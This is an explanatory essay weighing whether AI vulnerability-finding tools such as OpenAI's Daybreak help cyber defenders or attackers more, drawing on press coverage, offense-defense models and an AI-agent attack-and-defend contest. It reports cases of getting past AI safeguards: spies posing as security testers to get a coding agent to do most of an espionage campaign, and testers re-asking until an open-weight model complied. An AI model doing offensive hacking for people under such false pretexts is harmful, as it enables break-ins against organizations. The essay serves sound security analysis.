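# Do AI security tools such as OpenAI's Daybreak favor cyber defenders or attackers?

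## The Daybreak launch and what was said about it

Daybreak is a cybersecurity program from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. It gives other companies AI models that search their software for flaws, propose fixes and check that the fixes work. OpenAI announced it on 11 May 2026, according to IDM's *OpenAI Daybreak Joins AI Cybersecurity Arms Race*. About a month earlier, its rival Anthropic had started a similar effort, Project Glasswing. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic let only a small group of vetted partners use its model, Claude Mythos, because attackers could also use it to find flaws. OpenAI faced the same risk but chose to offer wider access, with checks on who was asking for it.

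The launch reopened an old argument in computer security about whether a new tool helps defenders or attackers more. Reporters also cited two documents from the week before, one by the World Economic Forum (WEF), which runs the annual Davos meeting, and one by the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Neither document mentions Daybreak, which OpenAI had not yet announced, and the coverage did not always describe them accurately.

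### The basic terms

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a flaw in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the JavaScript programs in web pages. V8 compiles those programs to make them faster, and its compiler wrongly skipped a safety check when it converted values to integers. As a result, an undefined value could come out as a very large number. If a program then used that number to pick an item from a list, V8 might also skip checking whether the list was that long, which could let the program read or overwrite memory that belonged to something else.

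A mistake of this kind is a *vulnerability*, or flaw, which is an error in software or its settings that someone could use to break in or cause harm. An *exploit* is the code or procedure that uses a vulnerability. Here it would be a script that triggers the miscalculation and then runs the attacker's own instructions inside Chrome. One flaw is often not enough, because V8 isolates its memory in a "sandbox" and escaping it generally takes a second flaw. OpenAI's model GPT-5.6-Cyber found both flaws, which together formed a chain.

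Google did not know about either V8 flaw, which made them *zero-days* as OpenAI uses the term, meaning flaws the software's maker has not yet discovered. The Indian broadcaster NDTV, citing IBM, reserves the term for unknown flaws that attackers are already using. The V8 flaws would not qualify under that definition, since OpenAI describes no attack that used them. A count of zero-days in OpenAI's sense may therefore consist entirely of flaws that nobody has exploited.

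Google's repair is a *patch*, a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. It protects users only once their copy of Chrome has been updated. OpenAI itself has written that vulnerability reports alone don't protect anyone.

Searching for flaws in a code base the size of V8 suits an *AI agent*, an AI model that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a code editor or a command line. The agent guesses where the code might fail, runs a test, reads the result and guesses again. In the V8 case, OpenAI's researchers confirmed the findings before reporting them to Google.

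All of this is *dual-use*, meaning it is useful for both defense and attack. Google's engineers can run a working exploit to confirm that the flaw is real, and run it again later to check that the patch holds. An attacker who has the same file before the patch arrives can use it to break in.

### What OpenAI offered in May

The launch page, OpenAI's *Frontier AI for cyber defenders*, promised help with ranking the most serious threats, writing and testing patches inside the customer's own code repository, and sending back evidence that each fix works. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, does the hands-on part. There were three levels of access:

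- GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards, for general use;
- GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber, which refuses fewer security requests from verified defenders;
- GPT-5.5-Cyber, a preview model that refuses fewer still, for specialists who break into systems with the owner's permission.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how the access levels differ, using a request for an exploit of an already published flaw in React, a toolkit for building websites. At the first level, the model refused. At the second, it wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on, but refused to target a live machine. At the third, it built the live attack.

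CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI's answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity*, the fullest report on the launch in the trade press, described GPT-5.5-Cyber as the tier with the highest capability. This is a little misleading, because OpenAI had written four days earlier that the preview was not meant to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, only more permissive. Little of the offer was new on 11 May. OpenAI had named the first organizations in Trusted Access on 16 April, in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), and had released GPT-5.5-Cyber to a limited group on 7 May. With Daybreak, OpenAI put these pieces under one name and invited any company to ask for a scan.

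The comments made in May were about weaker tools than Daybreak now includes. In August OpenAI introduced two access tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, and on 5 November it released another model, which OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* presents as a major leap in security research. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes* (2026) describes the newest additions, which are one set of agents that attacks a customer's web application and retests it after the repair, and another that prepares patches for engineers to review.

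### Who said what, and what they sell

The statements that circulated came mostly from CyberScoop, from OpenAI's own pages and from the Indian press.

| Speaker | Claim | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI | AI is about to become extremely good at cybersecurity, so companies should start securing themselves continuously now | Sells Daybreak |
| OpenAI's launch page | Defense should be part of software from the start, and AI shortens the way from finding a flaw to fixing it | Sells Daybreak |
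| Anthony Grieco, chief security and trust officer of Cisco | Frontier models multiply defenders' force, but the value lies in the framework around the model | Cisco sells security products and is an OpenAI launch partner |
| Dane Knecht, chief technology officer of Cloudflare | Stronger reasoning and more independent execution are a big step forward for security teams | Cloudflare sells network security and is an OpenAI launch partner |
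| Doug Merritt, chief executive of Aviatrix | The damage from a breach depends on how far an intruder can move, which no patching tool addresses | Aviatrix sells cloud security |
| Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of SpecterOps | AI speeds up parts of an attack, but the underlying problem is the paths from first entry to critical systems | SpecterOps sells a product that maps those paths, and works with OpenAI |
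| Rahul Tyagi, co-founder of Safe Security | AI lets small groups run attacks that once took elite talent and large budgets | Co-founded a security company |
| Vrajesh Bhavsar, chief executive of Operant AI | The turning point will be defense that watches AI agents while they run | Operant AI sells that kind of defense |

Altman argues that AI will soon be very good at cybersecurity and that companies can use it to secure themselves, so they should begin now. To show that AI favors defenders, the argument also needs the premise that attackers will benefit less from the same progress, or benefit later. OpenAI has argued elsewhere that attackers will benefit later, because trusted defenders can have the models before attackers use comparable ones at scale.

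The two partners' statements are weaker evidence than their place in the coverage suggests. Grieco made his remark in OpenAI's 7 May post about GPT-5.5, four days before Daybreak launched. CyberScoop kept the phrase "force multiplier" and his point about the framework, but dropped his warning against sacrificing trust for speed. Knecht did appear on the launch page, but Cyber Magazine's *Daybreak* describes him as excited about the *potential* of OpenAI's cyber capabilities. Neither man mentions a flaw that the models fixed or an attack that they stopped. Both are stating expectations, and their companies have a stake in the outcome.

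Merritt and Atkinson doubted that finding flaws faster determines how much damage a break-in does, though neither claimed that Daybreak would fail to find flaws. Each recommended the kind of thing his company sells. Merritt wanted containment, which means limiting what an intruder can reach after getting in. Atkinson wanted a view of the attack paths, which SpecterOps's product BloodHound provides.

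Atkinson had closer ties to OpenAI than CyberScoop indicated. The article presented him as one of several "other industry experts", but his firm, SpecterOps, was among the first organizations in Trusted Access, as SecurityBrief UK had reported in April. In a company post that month, Atkinson listed OpenAI among the organizations his firm had worked with and was already asking what attackers can reach once they are in (SpecterOps, 2026). His comment in May was therefore a view he already held, not a reaction to Daybreak. In June the firm joined a Daybreak partner program, which it described as a way to bring OpenAI's models to its own customers (SpecterOps, 2026). In August OpenAI's post on GPT-5.6-Cyber included praise from Atkinson, who said the model had finished in under a day work that earlier models had not resolved after weeks of intermittent effort.

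He probably hadn't changed his mind, since a model can greatly speed up vulnerability research and still leave a company unable to see how an attacker could get from a stolen helpdesk password to its payroll. But he had a business interest in making both statements, because doubt could help him promote a product and praise could please a partner. A reader who saw only one of the quotations would not know that.

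Tyagi's quoted remarks to NDTV were about AI in attack and defense generally, not Daybreak in particular. Besides the point about cheaper attacks, he warned that everyone might fail at once by relying on the same few models, and that attackers might turn a defensive AI against its owner. NDTV seems to have misread the program, describing it as an effort to make AI coding systems such as Codex more secure. According to OpenAI, Daybreak uses Codex to secure customers' software.

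Some of the vendors The Indian Express consulted had more mixed views. JP Mishra, founder of Deep Algorithms, thought AI-driven defense would not end attacks but could change their economics. Pankit Desai, chief executive of Sequretek, liked the move from periodic patching to continuous scanning but asked how well it would scale and who would hold the sensitive data that customers expose to it. The only academic among the commentators was Daniel Alabi, an assistant professor of electrical and computer engineering. In the University of Illinois' *OpenAI's Daybreak Bets on Agentic Cyber Defense* (2026), he valued the model's usefulness in multi-step work (find a bug, propose a patch, run the tests, read the failures, try again) more than its gains on benchmarks. His assessment concerns how practical the tool is and leaves open whether defenders or attackers benefit more.

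None of this proves anyone wrong. Merritt may well sell cloud security because he believes in containment. But the quotations do not work as a poll of expert opinion, and each argument needs evidence that its author did not supply.

### The WEF and IMF texts, and the headlines

The World Economic Forum's *Empowering Defenders* (2026), dated 4 May and written with the consulting firm KPMG, is a guide for executives who want to use AI in defense. It argues in one paragraph that AI can help defenders regain the advantage. Defenders must cover everything, while attackers need only one way in, which AI helps them find faster. But defenders hold internal data about their own systems, and AI can use it to judge, more precisely than attackers can, which risks matter. Akshay Joshi, head of the WEF's Centre for Cybersecurity, was more careful in the press release, reproduced in Scoop's *New Report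 Shows How AI Gives Cybersecurity Competitive Advantage* (2026), where he said that AI has the *potential* to shift the balance towards defenders.

The support for this is thin. For the step about internal data, the paper cites a 2024 document by Google, which builds its own security agents. The 20 case studies come from the organizations they describe, including the security vendors Check Point and Rubrik, and KPMG itself. Many report saving time. Accenture, for example, cut the time to check a website from 15 minutes to under one, and IBM shortened its investigations by 37%. These are real gains if the figures are accurate, but no case study compares them with what attackers gained over the same period. The paper also cites an IBM report that found breach costs were $1.9 million lower on average at organizations using AI extensively in security. According to the paper, larger and better-funded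 organizations adopt AI more, so some of the difference may come from their resources.

News coverage turned the WEF's manual for defenders into an alarm. On 9 May the Indian news agency ANI reported that cybersecurity was entering an "AI versus AI" era, in a story that The Tribune ran as *Cybersecurity entering AI-vs-AI era as attackers, defenders deploy autonomous systems*. ANI put the phrase in quotation marks and attributed the idea to the WEF paper, but the phrase appears nowhere in the paper. ANI did report the paper's examples of defensive AI at some length. NDTV then reduced the story to a "fresh warning" that the WEF had issued on Saturday, leaving out the paper's claim that defenders could regain the advantage. The paper had come out that Monday; Saturday was the date of ANI's story.

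News coverage similarly changed the meaning of the IMF's *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (2026), a 7 May post about the risk that one flaw in widely shared software could hit many banks together. The post uses "inevitably" once, in saying that defenses will be breached, so institutions must also limit how far an incident spreads and recover quickly. This is ordinary advice to plan for failure, and close to what Merritt was recommending. The headline of an Agence France-Presse story carried by eNCA, *IMF warns of 'inevitable' AI-powered threats to global financial system*, applied the word to the threats instead of the breaches. The story quoted the original sentence correctly further down, but left out the IMF's section on AI in defense, which calls AI "a critical part of the solution". NDTV changed the claim again, reporting that AI-powered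 threats could become an "inevitable" risk to the financial system. The IMF's *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (2026), a fuller note of 29 June, states both that AI can strengthen cyber defense and that it can heighten systemic risk.

The line that people may be the weakest link is NDTV's own, not the WEF's or the IMF's. It appears without attribution between two quotations from Tyagi, well below the article's references to both institutions.

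The original IMF and WEF texts disagree about whether attackers or defenders will have the advantage, which the coverage missed. The IMF gave the advantage to attackers because they can find and use a flaw faster than anyone can fix it, while the WEF expected defenders to win it back. Both could be right, since the IMF was describing the present and the WEF was describing what organizations might achieve if they deploy AI well. The IMF likewise expected benefits only where institutions invest in integration, governance and human oversight. Neither text defines "advantage" or gives a unit for measuring it.

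## What it means for a tool to favor defenders or attackers

The WEF and IMF texts lack a measure that scholars of war call the *offense-defense balance*, which compares what an attacker must spend to succeed with what a defender must spend to prevent it. The political scientist Robert Jervis proposed the idea in 1978 as a way to judge how likely states are to fight. Glaser and Kaufmann's *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* defines it for land wars as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. A common rule of thumb is that an invader needs three times the defender's forces.

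Computer networks have no territory to take, so anyone judging which side has the advantage must decide what counts as success. Slayton (2017), in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, compares the attacker's gains minus costs with the defender's gains minus costs. Her main case is Stuxnet, the American and Israeli sabotage of Iran's nuclear enrichment plant. It delayed the nuclear program by less than three months and probably cost the attackers far more than it cost Iran, largely because they needed spies to learn how the centrifuges worked. On cost alone, the defender had the advantage, but both sides valued the program so highly that the effort was worth the cost to each. Slayton concludes that an offense-defense balance exists only for a specific operation, with specific goals, between specific adversaries.

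Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reaches a similar view in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025). He points out that people use "offense-defense balance" to refer to money spent, damage done, the leverage a threat gives, and even the nuisance of remembering thirty passwords. Even money is hard to use as a measure, because published cost estimates for offensive operations differ by six orders of magnitude. Lohn doubts that a single definition is possible and thinks it is more useful to ask which way AI moves the current balance. This narrower question suits Daybreak better, though a tool that favors defenders in this sense can still leave attackers with an overall advantage.

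### Equal access, a head start and total harm

The debate about Daybreak mixes three questions: whom a tool helps more once both sides have it, whom it helps while only one side has it, and whether the total harm from attacks rises or falls. The IMF was talking about equal access when it wrote that attackers can use a flaw faster than anyone can fix it. OpenAI's argument depends on defenders getting the tool before attackers do. Tyagi's warning about small groups running attacks that once took elite talent is mostly about total harm, because it concerns the number of attackers.

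A tool that favors attackers at equal access may still do more good than harm if defenders get it early and use the time well. But a head start can also be worth very little. Lohn notes that a better model gives no advantage where a weaker one is good enough for the task, and that the side with a faster, less capable model may win if speed decides the outcome.

Total harm can rise even as defenders improve. Suppose criminals launch 1,000 attacks a year and 10% succeed, causing 100 break-ins. Defensive AI then cuts the success rate to 5%, but cheap attack tools raise the number of attempts to 10,000, so break-ins rise to 500. This worry is common. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that a shortage of skilled people has limited the number of attacks, and that AI could remove that limit.

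Even a count of break-ins may be too crude a measure. In *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) asks how to judge a world with more stolen data but fewer or shorter failures of critical systems. He also asks who gains if AI makes all cyber activity cheaper. Defenders would save more because they spend much more than attackers, but attackers could put their savings into more attacks. In international relations, *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm. The worst outcome in the model comes at an intermediate offensive advantage, where deterrence is expensive and wars are large. This result doesn't carry over directly to cybersecurity, but it shows that a greater offensive advantage need not mean more harm.

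The answers may also change over time. A report by Caleb Withers for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, found that AI had so far benefited defenders but that future frontier models could favor attackers (summarized in CNAS, 2025). In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) expect roughly the reverse order in the search for unknown flaws, where attackers may gain first and defenders later.

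### One hole and many steps

The oldest argument that attackers have the advantage, which the WEF repeated, is that an attacker needs only one way in, while the defender must close them all. It has three premises: no defender finds every flaw, the attacker will find one that the defender missed, and one is enough to do the damage.

The first premise is hard to reject. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, and the defender finds and fixes each with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The chance that none is left is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. If the probability per flaw rises to 0.999, the chance is about 90%, and a 50% chance requires about 0.993. With 1,000 flaws, even a defender who fixes each with probability 0.999 has only a 37% chance of fixing them all. By this measure, a defender has to be nearly perfect to do much better than a mediocre one.

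The second premise is weaker, since the attacker may not have found the flaws that the defender missed. Suppose the attacker finds each of the 100 flaws with probability 0.1. Against the defender who catches 95%, the probability that a given flaw is both open and known to the attacker is 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.005. The attacker then has about a 39% chance of having at least one usable flaw, rather than 99.4%.

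If both sides get a better tool, the share of flaws the defender misses might fall from 5% to 1% while the share the attacker finds rises from 10% to 50%. The product is still 0.005, and the attacker's chance is still 39%. So when both sides have equal access, the tool favors the defender only if it divides the share of flaws the defender misses by more than it multiplies the share the attacker finds. A vendor's figure for flaws found does not measure how much the tool increases the attacker's share.

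All of this assumes that the two searches are independent. Lohn shows why that assumption matters by imagining a strong defensive agent that finds and blocks a million methods of attack, and a weak offensive agent that finds a thousand. If both draw at random from a vast pool, the weak agent may well find some methods the defender hasn't blocked, and the attacker needs only one. But if the stronger agent finds everything the weaker one does, the attacker can't find an unblocked method without an agent of equal ability.

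The last premise, that one flaw is enough, is sometimes true. The Heartbleed bug of 2014 let attackers read private data directly from web servers. More often, an intruder has to get past a firewall, install software without alerting the antivirus program, and move data out without setting off a monitor, and a mistake at any point can end the attack. Here the chances of success at each step multiply against the attacker, so an intruder who must take ten steps undetected, with a 90% chance at each, succeeds about 35% of the time. If AI raises the chance per step to 99%, the intruder succeeds about 90% of the time. If better monitoring lowers the chance per step to 70%, the intruder succeeds about 3% of the time.

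An attacker with a 35% chance of success may be able to try again, and five independent attempts at those odds give an 88% chance of at least one success. That figure assumes that failing doesn't set the attacker back, which is often false because a failed attempt can reveal the attacker's tools and servers, and defenders can share what they learn. The advantage therefore depends on how much each failure hurts the attacker. Software that tries endlessly and changes its approach each time reduces that harm. Lohn seems to have grown more worried about this. His May 2025 brief called layered defenses promising against large numbers of intelligent attackers. By December, according to CSET's *Anthropic’s AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025), he warned that such defenses break down against attackers who adapt and operate at scale.

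The WEF responded to the argument that attackers need to find only one hole by saying that defenders hold internal data that attackers lack. Lohn makes a better case for this. A defender can record almost anything that happens on its own network, and can scan a gigabyte of its own software with the largest model it can afford. An intruder who tried to copy out that gigabyte, or to run a large model on the victim's machines, would risk setting off alarms.

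However, this advantage applies only inside the defender's network. An attacker can search open-source software for flaws at home, unobserved. Defenders also benefit from their internal data only if they examine it, and owning a network doesn't guarantee understanding it. Lohn quotes Rob Joyce, who once ran the US National Security Agency's offensive hacking team, as saying that his people took the time to know a target's network better than its designers did.

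### Why more searching can help attackers first

Garfinkel and Dafoe, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, examined how the balance between attack and defense changes as both sides invest more. Sean Lynn-Jones's 1995 definition treats the balance as a fixed ratio, so if $3 million of attack offsets $1 million of defense, then $6 million offsets $2 million. Glaser and Kaufmann tied the ratio to what the defender has deployed, so it can change as spending grows, but they said little about this.

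Their model of the search for flaws runs as follows. A system has *N* flaws. The attacker puts in effort *A* and the defender effort *D*, in units such that one unit finds one flaw on average. The attacker therefore finds *A* flaws, and the defender finds *D*, which is a share *D/N* of the total. Because the searches are independent, the defender has also found the same share of the attacker's flaws, and those no longer count. The attacker is left with

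*A* × (1 − *D/N*)

zero-days, in the sense of flaws unknown to the software's maker and users. Neither side can find more than *N*.

A better tool works in the model like extra effort. The table applies the formula to a system with 100 flaws.

| Situation | Attacker's effort | Defender's effort | Zero-days the attacker can expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both search a little | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Only the defender has a better tool | 10 | 50 | 5 |
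| Only the attacker has it | 50 | 10 | 45 |
| Both have it | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| Both have a far better one | 90 | 90 | 9 |
| Both find everything | 100 | 100 | 0 |

When both sides search a little, they rarely find the same flaws. The defender has found only one of the attacker's ten, so more searching by both sides mostly gives the attacker more flaws to exploit. As effort grows, the searches overlap more. Beyond 50 units of effort each, the attacker loses more flaws to the defender than it gains. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

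The table also shows why equal access and a head start need separate answers. A defender who gets the better tool first cuts the attacker's stock from nine zero-days to five. Once the attacker gets the tool too, the stock rises to 25, which is worse for the defender than before either had it. In this model, a head start has a lasting benefit only if the defender uses it to find nearly every vulnerability.

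By the same formula, an attacker needs one unit of effort to expect one zero-day against no defense, two units against a defense of 50, ten against 90 and 100 against 99. The defender's first 50 units double the effort the attacker needs, while the nine units from 90 to 99 multiply it by ten.

This makes it harder than it sounds for defenders to gain the advantage in the long run. The number of open flaws the attacker knows about starts to shrink once both sides have found more than half of all flaws, but an attacker who needs only one will probably still have it until nearly every flaw has been found. If each side has found exactly 99 of the 100 flaws, one remains open, and there is a 99% chance that the attacker has found it.

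For simplicity, the model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, that no new flaws appear during the search, and that finding the last flaw takes no more effort than finding the first. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that allowing for related discoveries or diminishing returns does not change the basic pattern. Related discoveries help the defender, and they think automated tools may well find more of the same flaws than people using their own methods do. If both sides ran the same tool and it always found the same flaws, the attacker would never end up with a zero-day, whatever the level of effort.

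The assumption about new flaws matters more. Programmers keep writing code, and AI helps them write more of it, so the supply of flaws may not run down as the model requires. Garfinkel and Dafoe say their long-run conclusion holds if defenders can find most of the flaws in their systems faster than new ones appear. In the model, the defender also fixes each flaw the moment they find it, with no patch gap. The model runs for a single round, so it can't represent an attacker who gets in early and stays.

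Their missile defense example suggests what happens if defenders never come close to finding every flaw. A warship fires interceptors at incoming missiles, and each interceptor has some chance of missing. If both sides double their missiles, twice as many get through. As long as the ship cannot fire enough interceptors to cover the sky, further investment by both sides keeps favoring the attacker. Whether AI-assisted bug hunting eventually favors defenders depends largely on whether they can find nearly all the flaws in software, as in the example with 100 flaws, or never come close, as in the missile example.

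### Reliability and friction

Security involves more than finding flaws. Lohn collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage, nine that defenders do, and 48 claims about what makes cyber conflict distinctive. He then asked how AI at different levels of ability would strengthen or weaken each one. He calls the result preliminary and says he did not judge whether the original arguments were sound. It is best read as a list of mechanisms to look for, since it gives no evidence of how strong any of them is.

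Defenders need their tools to be reliable, and attackers mostly don't. A patch that crashes a server can cause the same disruption as an attack. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded airlines. An exploit that fails nine times out of ten may still be good enough for an attacker. So attackers benefit more than defenders from a brilliant but erratic model, while a model that does routine tasks without mistakes helps defenders more. Lohn complains that AI developers win more praise for novel abilities than for consistency, and he wants funders to reward models that can change a setting or write a patch without error.

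Defenders can also make an attacker's AI less useful by deliberately adding delays to their systems. They can lock an account after too many wrong passwords, throttle suspicious connections, or require a person's approval before anyone encrypts or deletes critical files. An attacking agent that can make a thousand decisions a second gains little from its speed if the system accepts one request a minute. These delays reduce productivity somewhat, but they don't require the defender to have the better model.

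Lohn expects AI to harden systems as long as new flaws aren't discovered faster than defenders with AI can handle them. He expects defenders to gain more than attackers if their AI is reliable and they make good use of delays. In his forecast, the balance shifts furthest toward attackers if AI becomes good at finding new flaws and new methods of attack. He wrote in spring 2025, when AI mostly assisted human experts. GPT-5.6-Cyber has since found two linked flaws in Chrome's V8, which shows that the first part of that scenario, finding new flaws, has begun. His conditions about reliability and keeping pace are therefore more pressing.

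Lohn sees arguments for both sides if AI becomes as skilled as a human expert. If every organization had an expert AI defender, small firms could protect themselves as well as large companies do now. But security people commonly hold that the best attackers can breach any target given enough time, which suggests that expert AI attackers would often beat expert AI defenders. Lohn doesn't regard that as settled, because it assumes there will always be new flaws and techniques left to find. AI might let defenders find and fix most of them, or build more software that is mathematically proven to be free of certain kinds of flaws. This leaves him with the same uncertainty as Garfinkel and Dafoe.

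### A contest between AI agents

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, tested equal access directly by having AI agents attack and defend at the same time. In a game on Hack The Box, a platform for practicing hacking, two teams received identical Linux machines with security flaws. Each team had 15 minutes to protect its own machine while trying to break into the other's. Each ran one attacking agent and one defending agent, all using the same model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The defending agent had the administrator's password to its machine, while the attacking agent had only its target's network address.

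A team could earn up to 300 points for capturing "flags", which are secret files that prove how deep an intruder got, and up to 200 for keeping its own services running. Twelve of the 23 matches were draws, most commonly because neither team captured a flag and each kept all its services running. Only three of the 11 wins came from capturing flags. Several others went to the team whose defending agent had done less damage to its own team's services.

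The researchers then set aside the game's points and compared how often the 46 team entries succeeded at each job.

| What counts as success | Successes out of 46 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attack: got into the other team's machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defense: patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defense: patched a flaw and kept all services fully available | 11 | 23.9% |
| Defense: did both, and no intruder got in | 7 | 15.2% |

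If a patch alone counts as success, defenders clearly outperform attackers, and a gap that large would appear by chance only about 2% of the time if the two rates were equal. If the services must also stay up, more than half of the defensive successes no longer count. Defending agents often caused failures by changing settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote login, which illustrates Lohn's point about reliability.

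Balassone and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between attack and either of the stricter versions of defense, and they take this as a challenge to the claim that AI favors attackers. The challenge is weak because, with only 46 entries, the test could have missed a real difference. For defense with all services running, the data are compatible with anything from a 14-point lead for defense to a 22-point lead for attack. The researchers also recommend that defenders adopt the agent framework used in the test. Some of them work at Alias Robotics, the company that develops it.

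The strictest definition is also odd because it requires a patch as well as an intact machine, so a team that patched nothing and suffered no break-in counts as a failure. An owner who cared only about break-ins could read the same results as a 72% defensive success rate, since 33 of the 46 machines were not broken into. The attacking agent probably failed on many of those because it didn't find a way in or ran out of time. The researchers could not always tell which, because Hack The Box didn't give them a list of each machine's flaws.

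The contest differs even more from real networks. A real intruder may have months, can choose the weakest of thousands of targets, and can come back after failing. A real defender rarely has just one machine, with full control over it and no need to ask anyone before changing it. Many must wait for a software maker to supply the patch, then test it against systems that customers are using. Some of these differences would help the attacker and others would help the defender, such as the many steps between a first foothold and anything valuable, so shifting the contest's result in one direction wouldn't correct for them. People also sometimes had to redirect the agents. The model dates from May 2025, well over a year before GPT-6 Cyber. A newer model might complete more of the long attacks that ran out of time, or break fewer services while patching, and the result would depend on which of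 those improved more.

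## Whether defenders can get the tools first and keep the lead

OpenAI's case for Daybreak rests on giving defenders a head start. The fullest version of the argument is in OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), an action plan from April, shortly before the launch. Step by step, it runs as follows:

1. AI that is good at hacking will spread around the world, whatever any one lab does.
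2. Attackers will use whatever tools they can get, and will not wait.
3. Labs can equip trusted defenders before attackers catch up.
4. Defenders can turn this temporary lead into a lasting advantage.

OpenAI concludes that labs should give trusted defenders their best models quickly and at every level, instead of limiting them to "a very small number of approved partners". In the first two steps of its argument, OpenAI explains why withholding the models would not keep anyone safe for long. In the other two, it has to show that sharing them helps defenders more than attackers.

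OpenAI also acknowledges in the plan that criminals can do real harm with mid-tier models and don't need frontier models, the most capable ones available at a given time. If so, a head start with frontier models gives defenders little protection against attacks that weaker models can already support.

### Whether the capability will spread anyway

The main way attackers could catch up is through open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. When OpenAI began its trusted-access pilot in February, it predicted in *Trusted access for cyber* that many providers would soon offer models with strong hacking skills, some of them open-weight.

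The maker of a closed model can monitor how people use it, block requests, ban users and withdraw the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that a developer permanently loses these options once it publishes the weights. Users can often remove a model's trained refusals too, though there may be few to remove. When the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, AISI's testers repeated the request until it complied. Another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, refused none of the offensive tasks in a test by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

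"Whatever any one lab does" goes too far, though. One of the five parts of OpenAI's plan aims to prevent theft of its models and to stop *distillation*, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers. That work would be pointless if labs had no influence on how fast the capability spreads. OpenAI's *Security* news page lists a 30 September post on disrupting a coordinated distillation campaign.

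Governments can also slow the spread of closed models. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce told Anthropic to obtain licenses before giving any foreign person its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*). The order did not apply to Chinese developers, and a month later one of them, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3, whose weights it planned to publish by the end of July. OpenAI is probably right that the capability will spread, but defenders' head start depends on how soon it does, and labs have some control over that.

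### Attackers have not waited

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it identified as Chinese and state-sponsored had used Anthropic's coding agent to try to spy on about thirty organizations. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, and a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded. Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools* mentions a later case, an AI attack on Taiwan's government in August 2026 that ran autonomously from start to finish.

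The 2025 case strongly supports OpenAI's claim that attackers will not wait, but it is also a problem for the claim that defenders can get the tools first. The spies got Anthropic's own product to help them by posing as defensive security testers, so they had the same tool as any paying defender without needing an open-weight copy of a frontier model. Defenders therefore keep a head start only while open-weight models lag behind closed ones and while attackers can't make full use of the closed ones.

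### How far behind open-weight models are

The research group Epoch AI combines scores from several security tests into one index. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry, reports that the best open-weight model on this index in October 2026, GLM-5.3, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report that GLM-5.3 scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). They list Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, also from April, at 165 and the leading closed models at 171 by October, but warn that some of these scores come from only a few tests.

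Other estimates are similar. In July, AISI put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models four months older, but on long simulated attacks it only matched one nearly seven months older. Lyptus Research put the lag at about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months safety researchers find*.

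Epoch's figure does not show that the gap widened again after July. AISI compared release dates, while Mantell and Stewart counted back from October. A gap counted the second way grows by a month every month until a better open-weight model comes out.

A single number also does not show the large differences between tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports such differences across two tests that AISI ran with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). One test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine and measures how far it gets towards a working exploit for each. The other is a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack requires 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

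| Measure | Kimi K3 | Most capable closed models |
|---|---|---|
| V8 flaws turned into exploits that run the attacker's own code | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete network attacks | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

In July, the closed models still had their full lead in writing V8 exploits, but they had lost part of their lead in attacking weak networks, because an attacker can try again. A model that succeeds 10% of the time needs 22 independent attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success, while a model that succeeds 70% of the time needs two. The 10% rate is a rough estimate because it comes from one success in ten runs. The simulated network also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. On a real network, the first few failures might well get the attacker caught.

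The testers switched off the closed models' safeguards, so the models differed from the versions the public uses, as Woodward and Rogoyski rightly note. This is still a reasonable way to judge whether defenders have a head start, because Daybreak's approved users also get models with fewer restrictions. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

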